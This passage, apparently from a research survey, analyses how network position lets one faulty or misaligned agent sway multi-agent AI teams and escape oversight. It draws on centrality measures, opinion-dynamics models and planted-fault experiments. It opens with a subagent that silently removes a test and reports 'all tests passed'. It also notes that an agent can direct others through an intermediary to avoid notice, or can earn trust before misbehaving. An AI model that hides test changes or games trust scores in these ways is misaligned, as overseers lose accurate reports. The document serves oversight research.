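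The same problem could arise in a hierarchy of aligned AI agents. A coordinator that receives "all tests passed" from a subagent may never learn that the subagent removed a test it considered irrelevant. An overseer looking only for deception would miss this, because neither agent lied. Requiring subagents to report unresolved doubts and changes to the tests along with their conclusions would make such omissions easier to notice.

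### The cases nobody caught

Studies of known misconduct leave out undetected cases, and this can reverse their conclusions about who needs more supervision. Suppose 100 coordinators and 100 workers misbehave, and investigators catch 10 of the coordinators and 40 of the workers. Researchers studying the 50 known cases would find four workers for every coordinator and might conclude that workers need more supervision, although 90 of the 150 undetected cases involve coordinators.

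Many cases of misconduct may go undetected. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026), a study of a Swiss bid-rigging cartel, cites estimates that authorities detect and convict around 10 to 20 percent of such cartels each year. At a constant 15 percent, about one cartel in five would go undetected for ten years. These estimates depend heavily on cartels that authorities eventually caught, so the true rate is lower if some cartels are never found.

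The evidence about known networks is also uneven. Police who tap one suspect's phone record all of that suspect's calls, but learn about the other participants mainly from their calls with the suspect, so the suspect may look more central than they were. Baker and Faulkner compared only participants in conspiracies that had already come to light. Their results can show which positions led to conviction after exposure, but not which kinds of conspiracy were most likely to stay secret.

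Even the Barings case might never have entered the record. Leeson's losses were discovered only after they exceeded the bank's capital, and at one point in early February 1995 he had won back everything he had lost that year. If the markets had kept moving in his favor, he might have recovered the rest before anyone noticed. Experiments with planted faults avoid this bias toward detected cases, because researchers can also count the faults that the team misses.

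### Central, peripheral and boundary positions

Within these limits, the evidence on central positions is fairly consistent. Having many direct contacts exposes a person when those contacts know about the misconduct. But the person in control is not always the one who communicates most. *The structure of drug trafficking mafias* (Calderoni, 2012) notes that the most successful brokers, who connect people with no other link, tend to prefer indirect control because it is more secure. An overseer who ranks agents by how many messages they send could therefore overlook one that directs the others through a single intermediary.

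People on the periphery have fewer contacts who could expose them, but they usually have less influence too. *Legitimate strengths in criminal networks* (Morselli and Giguere, 2006) found that most participants from the legitimate world in the Montreal drug network had nominal roles and contributed little to the network's structure. A minority were more important and helped bring other participants together. A formal role outside an organization's core is therefore a poor guide to how much someone matters in it.

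People in boundary positions, which connect two organizations or two parts of one, can have a lot of influence while little of what they do is visible to others. Leeson held such a position between the Asian exchanges and London. Middle managers in the electrical conspiracies also held one, between their own companies and rivals, but they were particularly exposed because the people they dealt with at the rival companies could testify against them.

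Leeson escaped detection because nobody compared his positions in Osaka with those in Singapore. The Osaka exchange published his positions there every week, and these were consistent with his authorized strategy as long as he held opposite positions in Singapore. On February 24, 1995, Barings' managers believed the bank held 30,112 contracts on the Singapore exchange that bet on falling prices. According to *Not Just One Man*, it actually held 21,928 contracts that bet on rising prices.

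## Which positions in a network carry the most influence?

Network researchers calculate how central a position is from a map of who communicates with whom. *Centrality in Social Networks* (Freeman, 1979) traces the idea to Bavelas, who proposed in 1948 that a person's position in a small group's communications affects their influence on the group. Later researchers proposed so many measures that Freeman reviewed them and kept three, called degree, closeness and betweenness. The sociologist Phillip Bonacich introduced a fourth common measure, eigenvector centrality.

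### Four measures of a position

Each measure captures a different kind of leverage.

- Degree is the number of agents to which an agent has a direct link. It measures reach.
- Closeness is *n* − 1 divided by the total number of steps from an agent to all the others, taking the shortest route to each. It measures speed, because an agent a few steps from everyone can spread a message quickly.
- Betweenness is the number of pairs of other agents whose shortest route runs through the agent. If a pair has several equally short routes, the agent gets credit for the fraction it lies on. This measures control over what passes, since someone in the middle can influence a group by "withholding or distorting information in transmission", as Freeman puts it.
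- Eigenvector centrality gives each agent a score proportional to the sum of its neighbors' scores. It measures influence on the influential.

In *Power and Centrality*, Bonacich (1987) writes the eigenvector measure as *λe*ᵢ = Σ *R*ᵢⱼ*e*ⱼ, where *e*ᵢ is the score of agent *i*, *R*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agents *i* and *j* are linked and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is a constant that makes the equations solvable. The table applies all four measures to the nine-agent teams described earlier.

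| Position (nine agents) | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness | Eigenvector (highest in team = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 8 | 1.00 | 28 | 1.00 |
| Leaf of a star | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Member of a fully connected group | 8 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Top coordinator in a tree | 2 | 0.57 | 16 | 0.89 |
| Middle coordinator in a tree | 4 | 0.53 | 18 | 1.00 |
| Worker in a tree | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.45 |

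A leaf is one step from the hub and two steps from each of the seven other leaves, so its closeness is 8/15, or 0.53. The eight leaves form 28 pairs, and every route between them runs through the hub.

The star's hub and a member of the fully connected group have the same degree and closeness because both link directly to everyone. They differ only in betweenness, because the star's leaves must go through the hub to reach each other, while members of the fully connected group can do so directly. In the tree, the top coordinator has the highest closeness, but the middle coordinators, which relay everything between it and the workers, have more links and higher betweenness.

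Freeman's three centrality measures all reach their maximum at the center of a star network, and *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* notes that this could serve as a test of whether something is a proper centrality measure. The three agree partly because Freeman started from the intuition that this is the most central position possible.

The results also depend on what counts as a link. Suppose all nine agents in the star can read and write a shared folder. If the folder is counted as a tenth node, every pair of leaves has two equally short routes, one through the hub and one through the folder, and the hub's betweenness falls from 28 to 14. In practice, the hub's control weakens only if the leaves use the folder.

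Links in a hierarchy often run one way. Bonacich and Lloyd (2001), in *Eigenvector-like measures of centrality for asymmetric relations*, warn against using the eigenvector measure on one-way networks where some positions, such as the top of a chain of command, receive no links. Bonacich (1987) offers a more flexible measure. In one example, A gives orders to B, who gives orders to C and D. If each order has a probability *β* of being passed on, A directly or indirectly influences 1 + 2*β* others on average, and B influences 2, so A is more influential than B only if orders are passed on more than half the time. This is a version of Williamson's control loss, in which a coordinator at the top of a long hierarchy may have less effect on the work than one closer to it.

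A central position does not always bring power. Bonacich developed his centrality measure to explain bargaining experiments by Cook and colleagues in which the most central person did not do best. In one experiment, the most valuable links joined five people in a line, and each person could agree with one neighbor per round on how to split 24 points. The people on either side of the center averaged about 14 of the 24 points in deals with the central person, because each also had a neighbor at the end of the line with no other good trading partner. This could matter for AI agents that bargain over resources such as computing time, but when agents mainly pass on information, being connected to well-connected agents usually helps.

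### How opinions change in a group

Centrality describes an agent's position but does not predict how far it will shift the views of others. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, modeled this for groups of people who discuss a question repeatedly. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, applied a version of the model to teams of AI agents. An agent's opinion might be the probability it assigns to each answer to a question. After each round of messages, its new opinion is

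*b*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *γs*ᵢ + (1 − *γ*)*α* *b*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *α*) Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(*t*).

The first term pulls the agent back toward *s*ᵢ, the belief it held before the discussion, with strength *γ*. The second term keeps part of the agent's current opinion, *b*ᵢ(*t*), and *α* sets how slowly that opinion changes. The third term is the influence of the agent's neighbors. Each weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of agent *i*'s attention to its neighbors that goes to agent *j*, so agent *i*'s weights add up to 1.

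Suppose an agent gives a third of the weight to its original belief, a third to its current opinion and a third to its neighbors. Once opinions stop changing, its current and new opinions are the same, so the middle term no longer matters. The agent ends up halfway between its original belief and the average opinion of its neighbors. Its susceptibility, *ψ*, is then 0.5. In general,

*ψ* = (1 − *γ*)(1 − *α*) / (1 − (1 − *γ*)*α*).

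Each agent's final opinion is a weighted average of everyone's original beliefs. The weights include indirect influence, such as a leaf's effect on another leaf through the hub. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives these weights as the matrix *V* = (*I* − (*I* − *Θ*)*W*)⁻¹*Θ* for the more common version of the model, which has no separate term for the current opinion. Here, *W* contains the attention weights and *Θ* contains each agent's attachment to its original belief.

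### How much one immovable agent can win

Abedini and colleagues use the model to calculate how much of a team's final outcome comes from one agent that never changes its mind. They define the outcome as the average of all the agents' final opinions. In a team of *N* agents with susceptibility *ψ*, where *w* is the share of attention that the immovable agent receives from each of its neighbors, its share of the outcome is:

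- as the hub of a star, 1/*N* + (*N* − 1)*ψ*/*N*
- as a member of a fully connected group, 1/*N* + *w*(*N* − 1)*ψ* / [*N*(1 − *ψ*(1 − *w*))]
- as a leaf of a star, 1/*N* + *wψ*(1 + (*N* − 2)*ψ*) / [*N*(1 − *ψ*²(1 − *w*))]

These examples assume nine agents, a susceptibility of 0.5 and equal attention to every neighbor (*w* = 1/8). An immovable hub moves each of the eight leaves halfway to its own view, so its share is (1 + 8 × 0.5)/9, or 0.56. In a fully connected group, an immovable agent moves each of the others a ninth of the way, for a share of 0.21. An immovable leaf moves the hub 8 percent of the way and the other leaves 4 percent, for a share of 0.15. If all nine agents had equal influence, each would have a share of 0.11.

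| Position of the immovable agent | *ψ* = 0.2, nine agents | *ψ* = 0.5, nine agents | *ψ* = 0.8, nine agents | *ψ* = 0.5, 101 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Fully connected member | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Leaf | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Equal share, for comparison | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Much of the hub's share comes from its position rather than from being immovable. With *ψ* = 0.5, a hub as open to influence as every other agent would have a share of 0.37, compared with 0.11 for a member of the fully connected group and 0.08 for a leaf. Making an agent immovable multiplies its share by about 1.5 if it is the hub and nearly doubles it in the other two positions.

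The hub's share does not depend on *w* because a leaf has no other neighbor. All the attention a leaf gives other agents goes to the hub, however little it trusts the hub. A leaf can still protect itself by giving more weight to its own beliefs, but the model represents this as a lower *ψ*. In the other positions, the immovable agent competes with other agents for attention.

This also explains why adding agents does little to reduce the hub's share. Each new leaf listens only to the hub, and the hub moves it as far as it moves the other leaves, so the hub's share approaches *ψ* as the team grows. In a fully connected group with equal attention, each new member takes some attention away from the immovable agent, whose share falls toward zero. A leaf's share also falls toward zero because the hub divides its attention among more leaves.

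Larger teams give less protection if attention is unequal. An agent that holds half of everyone's attention in a fully connected group keeps about a third of the influence over the outcome at *ψ* = 0.5, however large the group becomes. An agent could hold that much attention if it is unusually persuasive or if its colleagues regard it as the expert.

If the other agents have no attachment to their original beliefs, a single agent that never changes its own belief eventually persuades them all. Its position doesn't affect this outcome, although persuading everyone takes longer from a leaf. Some attachment to an independent first judgment therefore protects a team, but agents that hold on to their first judgments too firmly cannot correct one another's mistakes.

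These shares would change if the hub alone wrote the final answer. An immovable hub would then control the whole outcome, and an immovable leaf would control only the 8 percent it gains by influencing the hub.

### How well the model fits real teams

Abedini and colleagues tested the Friedkin–Johnsen model on groups of four, six and eight agents, using six language models. The agents answered multiple-choice questions, some requiring common sense and others asking which software tool suited a request. Each agent first answered alone, then read its neighbors' messages and revised its answer over ten rounds, reporting each time how likely it thought each option was. The researchers instructed one agent to keep defending a wrong answer. They fitted the model's equation to the reported beliefs afterward, and the agents did not use it themselves.

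The fitted equation accounted for 85 to 98 percent of the variation in beliefs, depending on the language model and the type of question. When the researchers fitted it to only the first seven rounds and used it to predict the last three, it accounted for 77 to 97 percent. The fit was worst for the smallest language model, Mistral's 14-billion-parameter one. These figures are high, but the last three rounds are fairly easy to predict because opinions usually settle within ten rounds. The agents' instructions also specified how readily they should change their minds, which is one of the traits the equation describes.

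In six-agent teams, the researchers measured how often the immovable agent turned an initially correct answer into a wrong one. They used only questions that the other agents all answered correctly when no agent was arguing for a wrong answer. As predicted, the immovable agent succeeded most often as the hub (65 percent), less often in a fully connected group (33 percent) and least often as a leaf (24 percent). These figures cover changed answers to short questions, whereas experiments with faulty agents on whole tasks measure the damage to a team's work.

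Abedini and colleagues also tried to reduce the immovable agent's influence by giving each agent a trust score. Each agent first answered ten questions with known answers, and the system added a score for accuracy to its later messages. This reduced the rate of changed answers for all five language models tested, for example from 22 to 3 percent for Qwen3. But a good record can give a misaligned agent more influence. When the immovable agent behaved well on the first ten questions, its high score made the rate much higher than with no scores. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, it rose from 9 to 95 percent. Updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions lowered that rate to 15 percent.

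Other studies disagree about how susceptible agents are. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that small groups largely followed the Friedkin–Johnsen model, with average susceptibility above 80 percent. That study probably used the common form of the model, which *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) describes. That form has one term for the original opinion and one for the network's influence, so its susceptibility is not exactly the same as *ψ*.

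In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) found much less evidence for the Friedkin–Johnsen model. They gave 30 agents a range of starting opinions on climate change, vaccines or gun control and had them exchange posts. The model predicted the agents' opinions no better than a simpler one in which agents average what they hear. Adding a pull on all the agents toward the same opinion, whatever position they had been assigned, reduced the error in predicting the average opinion by up to 88 percent. Probine and colleagues caution that the pull may partly reflect their prompts and how they measured opinions.

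The two results may be more compatible than they look. The agents in Abedini and colleagues' experiments began by answering on their own, so their original beliefs were probably close to their language model's built-in view. If so, a pull toward one would look much like a pull toward the other. Probine and colleagues could tell the two pulls apart because they assigned the starting opinions.

The results also suggest that susceptibility varies greatly. Comparing the fitted weight on neighbors with the combined weight on the original and built-in opinions gives a figure equivalent to *ψ*. For gun control, this figure is about 0.01 for agents running on Llama 3.1 and 0.49 for those running on Gemma 3. In a team of nine, an immovable hub would have a share of about 0.12 with the Llama agents and 0.54 with the Gemma agents. To judge an agent's influence, an overseer therefore needs to know how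 firmly the other agents hold their views on the question, as well as how the network is connected. If all the agents run on one language model with a mistaken built-in view, that view may shape the outcome more than any one agent's position in the network does.

### How many agents can overturn a convention

A team may contain more than one misaligned agent, especially if it is large and many of its agents run on the same language model. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied how many agents it takes to overturn a convention that everyone else has accepted. They used the naming game, in which two agents meet, each chooses one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. No agent is given a reason to match the whole population, but a shared word usually emerges.

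Querying a language model for every meeting would have cost too much, so the simulated agents drew their choices from probabilities recorded in an earlier study. That study had given language models a description of each possible memory and measured how likely they were to choose each word. The behavior of the simulated populations closely matched that of populations that queried the models directly. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, which are all much older than today's leading models.

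The researchers tested how secure a convention was by starting 10,000 agents in agreement on one of two words, then replacing some with committed agents that always said the other. They defined the critical mass as the smallest committed share that changed the population's word in at least half of the runs. The networks differed in how evenly links were distributed. In the most uneven one, about half of the agents had four or five links and the best-connected 2.5 percent had 36 to 100.

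| Where the committed agents were | Median critical mass, most uneven network | Median critical mass, more even network |
|---|---|---|
| At the hubs | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| At random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| At the agents with fewest links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

The number of meetings each agent takes part in seems to explain nearly all of this difference. The simulation chooses a random link for each meeting, so an agent with twelve times as many links has twelve times as many meetings. By a rough calculation from the reported numbers of links, the best-connected 2.6 percent of agents, a random 16 percent, and the 35 percent with the fewest links each fill about 16 percent of the places in all meetings. On the more even network, the figure is about 13 percent for all three placements. In this game, a committed group's influence depends on its share of all meetings, which is proportional to its members'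 total degree (number of links).

For most of the language models, it took fewer randomly placed committed agents to overturn a convention on a sparse network than in a fully connected group. For example, overturning Phi-4's stronger conventions took a median of 29 percent of agents in the fully connected group, but 13 percent when each agent had only four links. Llama's stronger conventions instead took more committed agents to overturn on the sparse network. Tests on fully connected groups may therefore make a population look more secure than it would be on a real network.

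Individual cases also varied widely around the medians. Some of Llama's conventions collapsed without any committed agents. In seven cases where committed agents held the least-connected positions, the convention changed only when the entire population was committed. Passaro and colleagues add that the naming game is a simplified task, with two words and a short memory. Agents working on a software project can also check evidence, such as whether a program runs, which could make them harder to sway than agents who only need to match each other.

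### Permissions and visibility

Centrality and the Friedkin–Johnsen model concern influence over what other agents believe or say, but an agent can also cause harm directly. Suppose one leaf in the star of nine has permission to release the team's software to customers. Its degree is 1 and its betweenness is 0, like every other leaf's, but it could release a harmful program without persuading anyone. Bonacich warned that such measures ignore "differences in rights and duties" and can be very misleading when members differ in this way. At Barings, Leeson caused the losses by using his authority to trade, and his influence over what London believed helped to hide them.

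An overseer therefore needs a second map, showing which agents can change which files, accounts and systems. The overseer has to read the two maps together, because an influential agent can get another agent to use its permissions. A hub with no power to release software could still assign a leaf to do it, and the leaf may have no reason to object. An overseer who placed checks by centrality alone, or by permissions alone, would miss one of these two agents.

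None of these measures captures visibility. Freeman suggested that people with many contacts are more visible, in that others come to see them as major channels of information, but colleagues can know that someone is busy without knowing whether their work is honest. The hub of a star and a member of a fully connected group both have eight links, yet the member is far more visible if the group uses a common channel. If an overseer starts reading a copy of every message the hub sends and receives, the hub becomes much more visible, but its centrality and its share of the outcome stay the same.

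## How much harm does one faulty agent do in each structure?

The influence model predicts that an immovable hub sways a team much more than an immovable leaf does. Experiments with planted faults can test this on whole tasks, such as writing a program, and can compare teams of different shapes. Their rankings conflict: hierarchies lost the least performance in the experiments that Huang and colleagues first released in 2024, but failed almost every time in *When Messages Go Wrong*, from 2026. The two studies put different faults in different places, and the "flat" and "hierarchical" teams in one have little in common with those in the other.

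### Faulty workers in six systems

Huang and colleagues compared six existing systems, two for each of three structures. In the linear systems, work passes one way from agent to agent. In the flat systems, all communication goes both ways. The hierarchical systems combine one-way and two-way communication under a higher-level agent. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which are far weaker than today's models. They wrote short programs, solved arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translated sentences and judged which of two chatbots had answered better. The table gives average scores out of 100.

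| Structure | Model | No fault | One agent with rewritten instructions | Errors inserted into one agent's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | GPT-3.5 | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Linear | GPT-4o | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 |
| Flat | GPT-3.5 | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 |
| Flat | GPT-4o | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 |
| Hierarchical | GPT-3.5 | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 |
| Hierarchical | GPT-4o | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 |

The hierarchical systems lost the least with both models and both kinds of fault. They lost 5.5 points on average, compared with 10.5 for the flat systems and 23.7 for the linear systems. These figures are points on the 100-point scale, although the paper's summary gives them as percentages. The linear systems running on GPT-4o fell from 67 to 30 in the worst case, losing more than half their score.

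When one agent's instructions were rewritten to be harmful, the linear systems lost 17 points on GPT-3.5 and 37 on the stronger GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues explain that the faulty GPT-4o agents followed these instructions more reliably.

The averages also hide large differences between systems with the same structure. The next table shows the programming scores on GPT-3.5, with errors inserted into one worker's messages.

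| System | Structure | No fault | Faulty worker | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |

AgentVerse, a hierarchy, started from a higher score than MetaGPT, a linear system, but lost as many points. Most of the hierarchies' advantage on this task came from MAD, in which two debaters answer the same question and a judge decides.

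Besides their structure, the systems differed in their number of agents, which ranged from two to five, and in the agents' roles and instructions. Self-collaboration and SPP only write programs, so for the other three tasks the linear and flat results each come from a single system. Self-collaboration also runs its code through an external compiler, which rejects code with syntax errors. When the inserted errors were syntax errors, Self-collaboration lost less than a point, while MetaGPT lost 21.

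Huang and colleagues also ran a better-controlled test, in which teams of four agents tackled the 50 arithmetic problems. A star with one leader and three workers fell from 36 points to 30 or 28, depending on how the researchers planted the fault, a loss of three or four problems. A fully connected group fell from 28 points to 20 or 16, a loss of four or six problems. This favors the star, but the difference is too small to settle the question.

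Hierarchies also kept their lead when the systems ran on another model, Llama 3.1 70B, but the other two structures switched places. Inserted errors lowered the flat systems' scores by 40 points and the linear systems' scores by 35.

### When the fault is higher up

The faulty agent in the main experiments was always a worker, so the hierarchies' average loss of 5.5 points measures only the harm done by a faulty worker.

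Smaller follow-up tests suggest that faults higher up do more harm. In programming, MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, the agent that decides what the coder should build. Camel scored 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 when the agent that instructs the assistant was faulty. Each difference is between six and eight of the 164 problems. The scores for the faulty coder and faulty assistant also match scores the paper reports elsewhere for a different way of planting faults, so the comparison may not be entirely fair.

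AgentVerse is the only hierarchy in which Huang and colleagues reported faults above the solver, and they always combined these with a faulty solver.

| Faulty agents in AgentVerse (arithmetic) | Inserted errors | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 28 |
| Solver | 20 | 16 |
| Solver and critic | 14 | 14 |
| Solver and planner | 12 | 2 |

In AgentVerse, a faulty planner did more damage than a faulty critic, even though the critic delivers the final answer. The team solved seven of the 50 problems when rewritten instructions made the critic faulty, and only one when they made the planner faulty. A bad plan can send every later agent in the wrong direction, and the critic may then have no good solution to choose.

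*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of position more directly by introducing the same false claim at different points in two star-shaped teams. The claim reached every agent when it started at the hub, but when it started at a leaf it reached only 10 percent of agents in one team and 16 percent in the other. The influence model predicts this order, although the test measured how many agents adopted the claim and not the damage to finished work.

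### One strong agent among six weak ones

A team can also contain many faulty agents. In a Byzantine fault, part of a system may behave in any way, including sending false information. Classical methods for reaching agreement despite such faults need more than two thirds of the participants to be sound. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams of seven language-model agents often reached the right answer when six members were "malicious".

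But "malicious" here meant only that an agent ran on a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-4o mini. These agents tried to answer correctly and often did. On the math questions, between 63 and 71 percent of all the agents' first answers were right, which could not happen if six of the seven were always wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many agents with a harmful aim a team can tolerate.

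The experiment is more informative about position. Six of the seven agents were weak, so the one strong agent was at a leaf in a star with a "malicious center" and at the hub in a star with "malicious leaves." Each team answered ten math questions and ten harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game.

| Position of the strong agent | Math questions right | Harmless questions right |
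|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Leaf of a star | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Member of a fully connected group | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Ten questions are too few for a difference of one to be meaningful, but nine against one is hard to explain by chance. The larger gap is probably because only one agent, the hub, receives messages directly from a strong leaf.

In another version, each agent could adopt the answer of a more confident neighbor. The researchers estimated confidence from the model's internal activity. The share of agents that ended up with the right answer closely followed the strong agent's number of links. In a star, a strong leaf corrected only the hub, so two of seven agents were right (29 percent). In a chain, three were right (43 percent). When the strong agent was the hub or belonged to a fully connected group, all seven were right. A well-connected agent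 can spread a correct answer as effectively as a wrong one, so replacing a hub's model with a better one may help more than replacing a leaf's.

Zheng and colleagues also describe other placements, such as weak agents at the most central points of a random network, but they report results by position only for the star. They drew on the networks in NetSafe, an early study from 2024. According to Huang and colleagues, NetSafe varied the number of faulty agents and their arrangement but left out subjective tasks such as translation. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, cites both NetSafe and the Huang study as evidence that structure affects how fast a compromise spreads.

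### Faulty messages between sound agents

*When Messages Go Wrong* left every agent sound and put the faults into the messages between them. It compared three designs:

- In the sequential design, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
- The flat design adds one link to this chain, so that the worker's evidence also goes straight to the deciding agent.
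- In the hierarchical design, a supervisor gives the task to a worker, checks the evidence that comes back and makes the decision.

This flat team is a chain with a bypass rather than a group of equals. The hierarchical team has only one worker, so its supervisor never receives two versions of an answer to compare. Neither team resembles the one with the same name in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

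The researchers introduced a fault into each team and measured how often the team then failed tasks it had completed without the fault. Flat teams failed between 36.8 and 61.6 percent of the time, depending on the language model, while sequential and hierarchical teams failed between 96.5 and 97.2 percent of the time.

These figures combine six faults. In one, the worker's instructions never arrived. In the other five, the worker's evidence arrived for checking late, out of date, incomplete or corrupted, or did not arrive at all. Sending evidence for checking was the only stage where the flat team had a second route, and that route carried a clean copy because the software copied the evidence before introducing the fault.

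The flat teams succeeded about 67 percentage points more often than the others when the evidence went missing, and about 42 points more often when it was corrupted. When the fault came earlier, the difference was at most 0.7 points. Both of the flat team's routes start at the worker, so a worker without instructions has nothing to send on either one.

The results for administrative tasks on a website, with agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, show the difference between stages clearly.

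| Missing message | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for work | 91% succeed | 95% succeed | 87% succeed |
| An observation from a tool | 72% succeed | 63% succeed | 76% succeed |
| The worker's evidence | 0% succeed | 0% succeed | 94% succeed |

All three designs often recovered from a missing observation because the agents could look at the website again. Of 110 such runs with sequential and hierarchical teams, 82 obtained the information later, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs that never obtained it all failed. Once the worker had handed over its evidence, no agent in these teams looked anything up again, so runs that lost the handover message failed.

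The second route stopped helping when the same fault reached both. In one test, flat teams succeeded in all 18 runs where one route was corrupted and failed in all 18 where both were. A faulty worker would probably have the same effect as corruption on both routes, because both copies of its evidence would contain the same error.

A second route can also make faults harder to see. In another set of runs, the flat teams completed every task despite a fault, but in 97 percent of the runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence, which an overseer who looked only at the results would not have noticed.

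### Ordinary errors that nobody compares

Kim and colleagues measured how agents' ordinary mistakes built up in different teams, without planting any faults. The members of their "independent" teams worked alone, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them.

| Team | Tasks completed | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 |
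| Decentralized (fully connected) | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 |
| Centralized (star) | 46.3% | 4.4 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, from records of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because the single agent already failed on 53 percent of tasks. Kim and colleagues put the amplification in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. They also found no significant effect of error amplification on performance in a statistical model that accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency.

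The choice of measure even changes the ranking. Centralized teams had the lowest amplification of the four, but decentralized teams completed slightly more tasks.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of why a checking hub should help. Suppose *n* workers handle separate parts of a job, each makes an error with probability *p*, and the hub catches each error with probability *d*. If one uncaught error spoils the whole product, the team fails with probability

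1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

With eight workers, each with a 5 percent error rate, the team fails 34 percent of the time if nobody checks and 10 percent of the time if the hub catches three quarters of the errors. In this model, the hub is sound, but a faulty hub might catch nothing and add errors of its own.

### Why the rankings conflict

Much of the conflict comes from two features that the structures' names don't describe: whether the team has another source for the information the fault affects, and whether a sound agent compares the sources.

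| Team | Location of the fault | Another source to compare | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD (Huang and colleagues) | One of two debaters | The other debater's answer | 8.5 of 62 points |
| Self-collaboration (Huang and colleagues) | The only coder | None | 35 of 76 points |
| Flat team (*When Messages Go Wrong*) | Mostly one copy of the evidence | A clean second copy | 37–62% of runs |
| Hierarchical team (*When Messages Go Wrong*) | Mostly the only copy of the evidence | None | 96–97% of runs |

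In both MAD and the hierarchical team in *When Messages Go Wrong*, a top agent makes the decision, but only MAD's judge has another answer to choose when one is bad.

Comparing several agents' answers can limit the harm one faulty agent does. Suppose sound agents answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and one faulty agent is always wrong. If the faulty agent answers alone, the team is never right. If three agents answer and the majority wins, the fault lowers the team's accuracy from 90 to 64 percent, and with five agents it lowers it from 94 to 82 percent. Majority voting protects the team less if the sound agents tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model may.

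Extra agents do not provide this protection by themselves. Kim and colleagues' independent teams had several agents but no comparison of their outputs.

A team can also add checks without changing the rest of its structure. Huang and colleagues told the agents in Self-collaboration, a linear team, to challenge one another's work and added an inspector that reviewed every message. With a faulty coder following rewritten instructions, these checks raised the score from 43.3 to 75.0, recovering 96 percent of the drop from the team's fault-free score of 76.2. This is a favorable case, because the inspector was sound and saw everything.

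*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in MAS-FIRE, a 2026 experiment by Jia and colleagues, teams with feedback loops neutralized more than 40 percent of the faults that caused a linear team to fail. However, *OrchestraBench* (2026) notes that MAS-FIRE used three existing systems, including MetaGPT and Camel, to represent the different shapes. The teams therefore differed in more than shape, which is also a weakness of Huang and colleagues' main comparison.

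The kind of fault also matters, and its effect depends on the task. In the flat design tested in *When Messages Go Wrong*, corrupted evidence caused 99.6 percent of shopping tasks but only 3.1 percent of software repairs to fail. Incomplete evidence caused 53 percent of shopping tasks and all software repairs to fail. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, inserted errors sometimes improved the results. An obvious mistake could lead a teammate to ask for a correction, and the corrected version also fixed an older, unnoticed error.

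The language model can change the ranking too. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) gave teams harmful requests instead of a faulty member. Teams running on Qwen3-VL carried out 37 percent of the harmful tasks when arranged as a star, and about 20 percent when arranged as a chain or a fully connected group. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the fully connected group carried out the most. The structure makes little difference if the agents refuse reliably. With GPT-5.4, the rate was at most 3 percent in every arrangement.

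Flat designs can have opposite results. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, summarizes an experiment called MedSentry in which teams with a shared pool of information were the most vulnerable to spreading errors, while decentralized teams contained local errors before they spread. A study could reasonably call both arrangements flat, since neither necessarily has an agent in charge.

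### What the experiments have not varied

None of these experiments measured how the damage to the finished work changes when a single fault moves from a worker to the coordinator of an otherwise identical hierarchy. Xie and colleagues moved the fault but measured how far a claim spread. Huang and colleagues measured finished work, but in AgentVerse they tested a faulty planner only alongside a faulty solver. None of the experiments reports how much harm a faulty middle coordinator does in a hierarchy with several layers, where it controls most of what the top agent learns about the workers.

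No experiment used a faulty agent that chose when to misbehave, so a structure that tolerated these constant errors might not cope with selective ones. Most of the experiments recorded how much damage a fault did but not whether any agent had noticed it. *When Messages Go Wrong* did track silent failures, but none of its agents were faulty.

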